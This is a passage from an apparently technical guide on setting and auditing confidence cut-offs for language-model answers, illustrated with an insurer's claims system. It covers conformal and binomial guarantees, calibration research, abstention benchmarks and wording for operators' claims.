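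Twelve of the 20 divisions passed when a combination was chosen on one part of the data and tested once on another. None passed when all 125 combinations were searched on the same part with a Bonferroni correction, because the system found too few proofs to pass the corrected test. Each test part had 151 problems, and the system found a proof for only 28% of problems, or about 42. With δ = 0.05/125, a limit of 15% requires at least 49 released answers even if all of them are correct. With a better translation model, proofs were available much more often, and 17 of the 20 divisions passed despite the correction.

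Bourigault and colleagues also point out that the result covers only the answers the frozen system accepts. If the remaining cases go to another method, or to people such as the insurer's handlers, the error rate on those cases needs a separate test.

### Three methods that choose the cut-off and give a guarantee

The simplest approach is to test one fixed cut-off on separate claims, but this uses some of the labelled claims only to choose the cut-off. Three formal methods use the same labelled claims both to choose the cut-off and to provide a guarantee, though they differ in what they guarantee.

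**Selection with guaranteed risk**, which Geifman and El-Yaniv tested on small photographs, sorts the m labelled cases by score, tries the cut-off that releases about half of them, and computes the binomial limit there. If the limit is below the target, it tries a lower cut-off to release more answers, and otherwise a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ m steps, and each step uses δ divided by the number of steps. With 1,000 labelled claims there are ten steps, so each uses 0.005 instead of 0.05. For 5 errors in 500 answers, this raises the limit from 2.1% to 2.8%.

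The guarantee means that if many teams each drew their own labelled sample and ran the search, the true error rate would exceed the reported limit for fewer than a fraction δ of them. In five further tests on the same photographs, with targets from 2% to 6%, the error rate on new photographs was again below the limit each time, though only just in one case (4.86% against 4.91%). If the score ranks answers badly, the search can end with a limit far above the target, so a team has to check the limit rather than assume the method reached the target.

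**Learn then Test.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each cut-off as a hypothesis to reject. The team lists the cut-offs in advance. For each one, the hypothesis is that the true error rate is above the target α. The team then computes a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α:

p-value = P(k or fewer errors in n answers, at an error rate of α)

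A small p-value is evidence that the cut-off meets the target. Suppose the insurer had tested ten cut-offs this way on its 2,000 new claims, with a target of 5%. Here are three of the ten.

| Cut-off | Answered | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 800 | 17 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 1,300 | 48 | about 0.015 |
| 0.91 | 1,600 | 90 | about 0.9 |

With a Bonferroni correction, a cut-off passes if its p-value is at most 0.05/10 = 0.005, so 0.999 passes but 0.99 doesn't. The team can instead use fixed-sequence testing, where it tests the cut-offs in an order set in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and compares each p-value with the full 0.05. It stops at the first failure and keeps every cut-off that passed before it. With this method, 0.99 also passes if all the stricter cut-offs on the list pass.

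Fixed-sequence testing can fail at the first cut-off. Suppose the target is 5% and the strictest cut-off releases only 40 answers, all correct. The p-value is then 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13, and the procedure stops without certifying anything. A cut-off needs at least 59 released answers to pass at this target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues excluded cut-offs that released fewer than 25 answers in their experiment on photographs, which had a target of 15%.

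With probability at least 1 − δ, again over the draw of the labelled sample, all the cut-offs that passed meet the target. The team can therefore use the same data to choose any of them, such as the cheapest.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that limits an average loss instead. The method requires a loss that never rises when the rule becomes more cautious. The error rate among answered cases doesn't qualify, because a stricter cut-off can raise it, as it did in the table of ten claims.

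The number of wrong answers released out of all claims does qualify, since a higher cut-off can only remove some of them. The team chooses the lowest cut-off for which that cut-off and every stricter one satisfy

(wrong answers released + 1) / (labelled claims + 1) ≤ α

With α at 3%, the 0.99 cut-off satisfies this condition on the 2,000 claims (49/2,001 = 2.4%) and 0.91 doesn't (91/2,001 = 4.5%). The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all claims, so the share of answered claims that are wrong can be higher, up to 4.6% at 65% coverage and 15% at 20% coverage. An auditor who reads "risk below 3%" needs to know whether it means 3% of all claims or 3% of answered ones.

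The guarantee is also weaker. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it as an average over both the labelled sample and the next case, so a team with one particular sample may have a higher loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues applied the method to images of growths in the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of a growth's pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the method missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large share of the divisions must have been above 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee, but an insurer with a single system would probably prefer a limit that holds for its own sample with 95% confidence.

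| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee averages over or allows for |
|---|---|---|
| One test of a fixed cut-off | Error rate among answered cases | Fails for at most a share δ of test samples |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Error rate among answered cases, at the chosen cut-off | Fails for at most a share δ of labelled samples |
| *Learn then Test* | Error rate among answered cases, at every cut-off that passes | Fails for at most a share δ of labelled samples |
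| *Conformal Risk Control* | Average loss, such as wrong answers released per claim received | Holds on average over labelled samples and the next case |

All four methods rely on the live claims resembling the labelled ones. Conformal risk control needs the labelled and live claims to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The other methods make the stronger assumption that claims are drawn independently from one fixed population. Under either assumption, the guarantees cover next year's claims only if those claims come from the same population as the labelled ones. Each guarantee describes a rate or an average, so it provides little information about any single claim.

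### Guarantees for language-model abstention

Researchers have tried to extend conformal risk control to the error rate among answered cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that if the loss never rises as the cut-off becomes more cautious, the chosen cut-off is stable, meaning that adding or removing one labelled case can't do much harm. The second shows that stability implies control of the risk. This second part also applies to other losses if stability can be proved another way.

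*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows why this proof matters. It constructs an exact example, with independent cases, in which an earlier method's true error rate exceeds the target, α. That method scored each released answer −α if it was correct and 1 − α if it was wrong, so a negative average score meant an error rate below α. It then chose the loosest cut-off at which the total score was low enough. The true error rate can still exceed α because the total can rise and fall as the cut-off moves, and the method selects a point where it happens to be low.

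The paper's own method starts from a strict cut-off that separate data have shown to be safe, then lowers it far enough to release a limited number of further labelled cases. That number depends on the safety margin, which is coverage at the strict cut-off multiplied by the gap between the target error rate and the error rate at that cut-off. Suppose the insurer starts from a cut-off of 0.999, with 40% coverage, an error rate of 2% and a target of 5%. The margin is 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012. With 1,000 labelled claims for the final choice, the formula allows only ten more, so the system can release at most 410 answers instead of 400. In tests on three sets of questions, the method raised coverage usefully in some settings and very little where the margin was small. For most insurers, a single test of a fixed cut-off would be simpler and would probably release more answers.

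Other recent methods offer guarantees that sound similar but cover different things. *SAFER* (2025) uses the exact binomial limit to decide how many answers to sample from a model. Its first stage limits the chance that all the sampled answers are wrong, but the answer a system releases could still be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees on both the probability of answering and the probability that the answer is correct. In its experiments, 75% of the released answers were correct, so a guarantee can hold even when the error rate is too high for an insurer to accept.

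*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that replaces doubtful statements with vaguer ones instead of withholding them. The researchers set the cut-off using a random 30% of the prompts and repeated this 100 times for each combination of model and data. The error rate was generally close to the target but varied between repetitions, which they attribute to the small samples. A team that runs such a procedure only once won't know how close its error rate is to the target.

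### When live claims differ from the test claims

The overall error rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that, among answered claims, routine ones have an error rate of 1% and rare ones 15%. If 95% are routine, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7%

After a storm brings in unusual claims, the mix among answered claims might be 70% routine and 30% rare. The cut-off is the same, and so is the error rate within each group, but the overall rate is now

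0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 15% = 5.2%

A test on the ordinary mix could have given only a rough estimate of the 15% error rate on rare claims. In a sample of 500 answered claims, only 25 are rare, and with 4 errors among them the upper limit on that group's error rate is about 33%. The team can instead sample rare claims more heavily and weight the results afterwards. For example, it might find 5 errors in 500 answered routine claims and 45 in 300 answered rare claims. At 97.5% confidence for each group, the upper limits are 2.3% and 19.6%. Weighting these by the expected mix gives an overall limit, at 95% confidence, of 3.2% in normal times and 7.5% after the storm. The insurer can then decide before the storm to send rare claims to handlers.

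This calculation works only if the error rate within each group stays the same, and that rate may change when the questions are of a new kind. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of those and questions from five other sources. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. At an accuracy of 80%, a cut-off on its own probabilities allowed it to answer 48% of the mixture. A separate predictor of errors, whose training included some unfamiliar questions from a different source, raised this to 56%. Even a few labelled cases from outside the usual range can therefore help.

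Validation sets often lack unanswerable questions. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention with four models on nine sets of questions, three of which included questions that could not be answered from the information given. It measured accuracy as how often a method answered when the model would be right or abstained when it would be wrong. A rule based on token probabilities was 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate on the sets with unanswerable questions than on the others in the same field. The sets also differ in other ways, so the unanswerable questions do not explain the whole difference. But a claim without a plumber's report may be unanswerable too, and an insurer that tests only on complete files would not learn how well the score works on such claims.

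The error rate can also be too high in a subgroup when the overall rate looks acceptable. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this with three small models on multiple-choice science questions, using the log-probability of the chosen option as the score. The target was an error rate of at most 10%, with no more than a 5% chance of exceeding it. When the researchers changed the mix of easy and hard questions between calibration and testing, a single cut-off exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. They first defined difficulty by the same score, which could have produced the effect artificially, but the failure persisted when they used another model's score instead.

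Even when the mix did not change, the error rate under the single cut-off exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials instead of 5%. The researchers attribute this to small calibration sets of about 586 questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because an exact binomial limit widens for small samples and remains valid. Two of their choices probably contributed. They picked the loosest of 100 cut-offs on the same data without correcting for the search, and they counted a trial as a failure whenever the measured error rate on the test half was above 10%, which can happen by chance when the true rate is lower.

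The study's remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group and divide δ by the number of groups. No trial then exceeded the limit for two of the models, although a true failure rate of about 0.6% is still consistent with 500 trials without a failure. The separate cut-offs also reduced coverage, from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third model, Gemma-3-4B, answered only 8.4% of the questions.

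Small groups are the main obstacle. The study left out groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions. To meet a 10% error target, a single group needs 29 answered cases with no errors. With five groups and δ corrected to 0.01, each needs 44. An insurer with a 5% target and five types of claim would need 90 error-free answers for each type. If it can't collect that many for a type, it should send those claims to handlers or say that the overall result doesn't cover that type separately.

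*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses cut-offs tuned on held-out data but offers no guarantee if live questions differ from those data. An insurer's test report should include the same caveat and state the period and types of claim that the test covered.

### Auditing the live system

Once the system is running, handlers see only the claims it escalates, so any model errors they find are ones the cut-off caught. The errors it missed are in the released answers, which nobody checks unless the insurer arranges it. Complaints are a poor substitute for that check, because customers may complain when the system rejects a valid claim but almost certainly won't when it pays an invalid one.

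The insurer therefore has to audit a random sample of answered claims, including some with scores close to 1. Handlers label these claims as they did in the test, without seeing the model's answer. If the system receives 1,000 claims a day and answers 65% of them, it releases about 19,500 answers in a 30-day month, so an audit of 300 covers about 1.5%. The insurer can sample rare types of claim at a higher rate, provided it records the sampling rates and weights the results accordingly.

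Before the first audit, the insurer should write down what it will do in response to the results. With a limit of 5%, 300 audited answers should contain at most 15 errors. A reasonable rule is to investigate at 16 errors and suspend automatic answering at 23, where the lower 95% limit on the true error rate is above 5%. If the true rate stays at 3.7%, as in the test, this rule will lead to an unnecessary investigation about one month in ten and almost never to suspension. If the rate doubles to 7.4%, the first monthly audit will lead to an investigation 93% of the time but to suspension only about half the time. If the rate triples, the first audit will lead to suspension about 98% of the time. An insurer that needs to notice a doubling sooner has to audit more claims.

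Some warning signs are visible within hours, without labelled cases. If coverage jumps from 65% to 80% in a week, or the share of storm claims triples, the old test may no longer apply. But these figures can't confirm that the system is still accurate, because the answers may get worse while the scores look the same.

Some changes call for a new test even if the audits look good.

| What changed | Examples |
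|---|---|
| The model | New version, different host, different quantisation, further training |
| How it runs | Prompt, reasoning effort, temperature, output format, documents supplied |
| The score | Formula, answer extraction, number of alternatives returned, cut-off |
| The claims | New product, region, language or way of submitting, or a mix outside the tested range |
| The correct answer | New policy wording, a court ruling, revised instructions to handlers |

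The case in the last row is easy to miss because neither the model nor the claims have changed. After a court ruling narrows the exclusion for slow leaks, some answers that were correct in the test become wrong, but their scores stay as high as before. The labels on the affected claims are also wrong, so handlers have to relabel those claims before anyone can reuse them.

The insurer should suspend automatic answering, without waiting for the monthly count, if the provider replaces the model, if many scores are missing, or if a handler finds an error that probably affects many claims, such as a policy date that the model always misreads. It should also do so if the audits stop, since it then has no evidence about released answers. During a suspension every claim goes to a handler, which nearly triples the handlers' work from 350 claims a day to 1,000. It therefore helps to be able to suspend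 automatic answering for a single type of claim when the fault is confined to that type.

To resume, the team needs a new test on claims that it didn't use to find or fix the fault. The claims that revealed the misread date will all pass once the team has corrected it, but the correction may have introduced an error that affects other claims.

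## Why a high score does not guarantee a correct answer

The insurer's 0.99 cut-off passed its test, but 48 of the 1,300 answers released during the test were wrong, and all 48 had scored at least 0.99. If the model answers "covered" on a new claim with a probability of 0.995, that answer could still be wrong.

### Where the inference breaks

The argument for trusting the answer usually goes like this:

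1. The model gave "covered" a probability of 0.995.
2. In the test, answers that scored 0.99 or higher were usually right.
3. So this answer is right.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because "usually" allows exceptions and this claim could be one. The first premise describes the model's output, provided the software read the right tokens. The second summarizes 1,300 test answers, of which 96.3% were right.

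The insurer can still expect about 96 of every 100 answers released this way to be right, if the new claims come from the same population as the test claims. That is enough to decide whether automation is worthwhile. The insurer can also use 96% as its best estimate of the probability that the answer for the new claim is right, as long as nobody knows anything else relevant about that claim.

Often the insurer knows something about a claim that changes how likely the answer is to be correct. Suppose 1,200 of the released test answers were for claims with a plumber's report, and 24 of them were wrong. The other 100 claims had no report, and 24 of those answers were also wrong. About 96% of all the released answers were correct, but for a new claim without a report, the better estimate is 76%, even though its score is the same. The insurer could also divide the claims by age of house or type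 of pipe, and the estimate would change again. If it kept dividing them, the group would eventually contain only the new claim, with no test answers from which to measure an error rate.

### Why the score carries information at all

Language models first learn by predicting text. At each position, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose that passages of a certain kind continue with "covered" 70% of the time and "excluded" 30% of the time. If the model gives "covered" a probability of p and "excluded" the rest, its average loss is

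−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

If one of two possible continuations occurs 70% of the time and the model gives it probability p, the average log loss is 0.76 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.61, its minimum, at p = 0.7. Training therefore rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from single tokens to whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on that group would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They conjecture that training makes these easy improvements when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end at each answer. They have only partial proofs of this conjecture,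 but their experiments support it.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often each option was right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely after the initial training on text, but much less closely after the later training that prepared it for release.

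The link between confidence and correctness can also weaken on a new kind of question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model only on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task where it had to supply the last word of a story.

### What is likely in text and what is true

Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in text. If 80% of the passages on some subject repeat the same mistake, the model minimises its loss by giving that mistake a probability of 0.8. A model can therefore predict text perfectly and still give a false statement a high probability.

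For trivia and exam questions, the most probable answer is usually correct, because most texts that name the capital of France name the right city. But whether an insurance policy covers a particular pipe depends on the policy's wording and on facts that the model probably never saw in training. The model has to work out the answer from the prompt, and the frequencies it learned from other policies may be a poor guide.

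### What later training does to the link

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through further training, some of which rewards it for the answer it gives, regardless of the probability it assigned to that answer. Suppose the right answer is A for 60% of a group of questions and B for the rest, and the model can't tell which questions are which. It gets 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them right if it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, but 60% right if it always answers A. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is still right for only 60% of the questions.

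Kadavath and colleagues found badly calibrated probabilities in models trained with human feedback. Dividing all the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions, but they warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training on instructions also generally weakened calibration, and that more steps usually weakened it further. More steps of the initial training on text improved it.

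Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, covering more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Models given further training were often overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, a version further trained on people's preferences between responses was clearly worse calibrated than both the original and a version trained to imitate example responses.

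Written reasoning also left the models poorly calibrated on mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples, so the models were underconfident. On harder problems, the models with later training were overconfident. These results measure agreement across samples, not the probability of an answer after a single trace, which answer conditioning can push close to 1. They still suggest that an insurer can't correct for later training with one fixed adjustment, because the direction of the error changes with the difficulty of the task.

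Later training can also affect how a model words its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, a program that scores responses so that training can favour the better ones. The reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers that expressed certainty, and −1.86 to answers that expressed doubt. Training on such scores would discourage a model from writing "I'm not sure", whatever its token probabilities were.

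*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a training method that adds a second reward, intended to make agreement among a model's sampled answers a better sign that they are correct. Even if this works well, it would improve calibration over many answers, and some confident answers would still be wrong.

### Errors that score high

The most obvious risk is that a model has learned a common falsehood. For example, many homeowners believe that a home policy covers any kind of water damage, and a model could have learned this belief from what they write. The evidence on this risk is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, when the questions included answer options. Gabriel and Wang do not expect their first-token score to catch false answers to which the model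 gives a high probability, but they didn't test this separately. The closest measurement comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that token probability was poor at detecting errors that a model repeats in every run. They did not establish how many of those errors were popular misconceptions.

A model can also misread a question and then reason correctly from the mistake. If it mistakes the date the customer discovered the leak for the date the leak began, it may conclude that the damage was sudden, and every later step will be consistent with that conclusion. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, use the term "committed failure" for a wrong path that a model adopts early and then follows. They tested how well measures of uncertainty over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each trace predicted a wrong final answer. The whole trace predicted errors best where the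 model stayed uncertain throughout, but where committed failures dominated, some early part of the trace did better because the later tokens added mostly noise.

The predictions that follow from this division held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and question set. Some caution is warranted because picking the best of six lengths can produce an early peak by chance. The study also doesn't count how many committed failures began with a misreading. Still, the result is a reason to doubt a high probability at the very end of a trace, even when repeated runs agree.

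Questions with several right answers cause a different problem. If three exclusions apply to a claim and the model lists only one, the exclusion it names is correct but the answer is incomplete. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid timetable under a set of constraints, or every group of numbers that adds up to a target. They compared the models' stated confidence with the share of valid solutions the models had found. For models that reasoned briefly, the average gap on the timetables was more than 78 percentage points in every model family. Longer reasoning reduced the gap by at least 18 points. It fell below ten points for OpenAI's model but stayed above 56 for the open models.

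A correct answer may also get a low score here. If two exclusions are equally good answers and the model divides its probability between them, each scores about 0.5, and the system escalates a correct answer. The insurer can avoid both problems by asking about each exclusion separately, so that every question has one answer.

These errors can all happen by accident, but someone who can add text to the model's input may also be able to raise the score of a wrong answer on purpose.

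### Questions the file cannot answer

Some claims have no right answer yet because the file is incomplete or contradicts itself. For example, the customer may write that the pipe burst on 3 March, while the plumber's report describes a leak dating from January. The correct response is to ask, but a system that must choose between "covered", "excluded" and "partly" will still pick one, and its choice may score high, especially if the score is normalised over the three labels.

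A fourth label such as "cannot decide" is sensible, but the insurer would have to test whether the model uses it. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse. Their largest model chose that option too rarely, and even twenty worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this.

Newer models also answer when they shouldn't. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) uses 2,079 questions about images and documents, about half of them altered so that the evidence no longer supports an answer. The table gives results for the questions based on science, engineering and medical exams. The second prompt warned the models about the consequences of a wrong answer.

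| Model and prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 1.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with warning | 41.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5, standard | 4.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5, with warning | 37.2% | 61.8% |

The warning helped a lot and only modestly reduced correct answers, but both models still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning under the standard prompt made almost no difference. When a second copy of Claude checked the first one's answer, the system abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable questions but was right on only 38.2% of the answerable ones. The models tended to abstain when an image or text was missing altogether, but they tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. An insurer should worry about this in the case of the two dates. Both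 companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. Some questions rest on a false premise, some lack necessary details, and some have answers that changed after the model's training data ended. The unanswerable mathematics and science questions are ordinary ones with everything before the final question deleted. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

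Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of the reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they were trained. The extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented details that were missing from the questions. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and fell on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

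The models date from 2024 and early 2025. A smaller language model classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched human judgements only 88% of the time, so small differences in the results are unreliable. A prompt that described when to abstain improved results for both ordinary and reasoning models.

The traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that models' internal activity distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, but the models failed to abstain. An insurer could use software to search the traces for such doubts and escalate the claims where it finds them. The software would also escalate many sound answers, particularly from models trained to question themselves routinely.

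To test outdated facts, AbstentionBench used questions whose answers had changed since the model's training data ended. On these questions, models that answered more accurately tended to abstain less. An insurer has the same problem when it raises a payout limit in September but the prompt still contains the old policy wording. The model can read the old limit correctly and give it a probability of 0.999, because nothing in the prompt suggests the limit has changed.

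*AbstentionBench* measures what models write, so it doesn't show whether a cut-off on their scores would have caught these errors. A cut-off might catch some, since Madhusudhan and colleagues found that simple confidence rules did better than leaving the decision to the model under the standard prompt. But the token-probability rule that Gourabathina and colleagues tested did worse on question sets that included unanswerable questions. The insurer can check this on its own claims by removing the plumber's report from some labelled files and counting how many of the resulting answers still score above 0.99.

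### An average is not a promise about one claim

The test gave the insurer an upper limit of 4.7% on the error rate among all released answers, but the rate could be higher for some groups of answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

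The patient would want a guarantee that holds for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Earlier researchers proved that no useful distribution-free method, meaning one that makes no assumptions about the population, can provide this. To do so for a quantity such as blood pressure, the method would have to predict ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) covers cases with only two outcomes, such as whether an answer is right or wrong. At one insurer, every released answer might have a 90% chance of being right. At another, each answer might be either certain to be right or certain to be wrong, with the wrong 10% scattered without any pattern. If no two claims are exactly alike, each labelled claim shows only one outcome, so the two insurers' data look the same. Yet the true probability that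 the answer to a given claim is right is 0.9 at the first insurer and either 0 or 1 at the second. A method that has to work for both must therefore give a wide range for that probability.

Barber works out how wide. Suppose the method must be correct 95% of the time and every answer really has the same chance of being right. The ranges then have to be at least this wide on average:

| True chance that each answer is right | Minimum average width of the range |
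|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 |

These widths don't depend on the number of labelled claims. The result assumes that exact repeats never occur, which is nearly true of long claim files.

The insurer can get narrower ranges if it assumes that similar claims have similar chances of a correct answer. This assumption is often reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on it. It can fail when two burst-pipe claims look almost identical but differ in one date that the model misreads.

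A compromise would be to limit the error rate in every group that makes up at least 10% of claims, however the group is defined. Keeping the overall error rate below 0.5% would keep the rate in every such group below 5%, even if all the errors fell in one group. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. The problem becomes manageable if the insurer names a limited number of groups in advance, such as pipe, storm and theft claims, and tests each one. Researchers are still working on such compromises, as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes.

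### "No method guarantees correctness"

Handlers make mistakes and every check can fail, but some checks establish something about the particular answer, which a score doesn't. For example, if the model writes a short program that calculates payouts, a person can test it on cases where the correct payout is known.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 0.995 | The model gave these tokens a high probability after this trace | The program, in any respect |
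| A passing test | The program returns the expected payout for the inputs tested | Its results for other inputs, or the expected payout itself |
| A checked proof | The program has a stated property for all inputs, such as never paying more than the sum insured | The stated property may not be what the policy requires |

Suppose a model writes a program to calculate insurance payouts. If the damage is 1,200 and the customer pays the first 250, the program should return 950. A test can compare the program's output with that figure, which someone worked out independently. The log-probability score doesn't involve an independent comparison, because it comes from the same model that wrote the program.

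Proofs and tests also have gaps. They depend on the software that runs them, and neither can establish that the damage was 1,200. A proof also applies only to the formal statement, which may mistranslate the original question. This is one reason Bourigault and colleagues still had to measure an error rate among answers that their computer-checked proofs supported. But these gaps are specific, and a person can examine them one at a time, whereas a score of 0.995 offers nothing comparable to examine.

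A score is useful because it is available even where no proof or test exists, such as when deciding whether damage to a kitchen ceiling was sudden. Gabriel and Wang recommend their score as a first check that takes little compute, and advise adding source retrieval, external verification or human review where confident errors would be dangerous.

### What an operator may claim

The table uses the insurer's test results. The wordings marked "no" go beyond what a score and a tested cut-off can support.

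| Wording | Acceptable? | Evidence needed, or a better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The model gave this answer a probability of 0.995." | yes | Logged log-probabilities, with the settings that produced them |
| "In our test, 3.7% of the 1,300 released answers were wrong." | yes | Correct labels for a representative sample that played no part in choosing the cut-off |
| "We are 95% confident that the error rate among released answers was below 4.7% for the population we tested." | yes | A random sample, a cut-off fixed in advance and an exact binomial limit |
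| "The error rate is still below 5%." | only with recent audits | A random audit of released answers whose upper limit is below 5% |
| "The error rate is below 5% for storm claims." | only with a separate test | Enough released storm claims to give an upper limit below 5% for that group |
| "This answer has a 99.5% chance of being right." | no | "In our test, 96% of answers that scored at least 0.99 were right." |
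| "The system has verified this answer." | no | Name the check and what it covered, such as "The payout matches our recalculation." |
| "The system escalates every doubtful claim." | no | "The system escalates answers that score below 0.99." |
| "Answers above the cut-off are correct." | no | No test of a sample can support this |

The same limits apply when a customer disputes a decision. The insurer may record the score in the file, but its reply should give the policy clause and the facts that justify the decision. If nobody at the insurer can supply those, a handler needs to decide the claim again, whatever the score.
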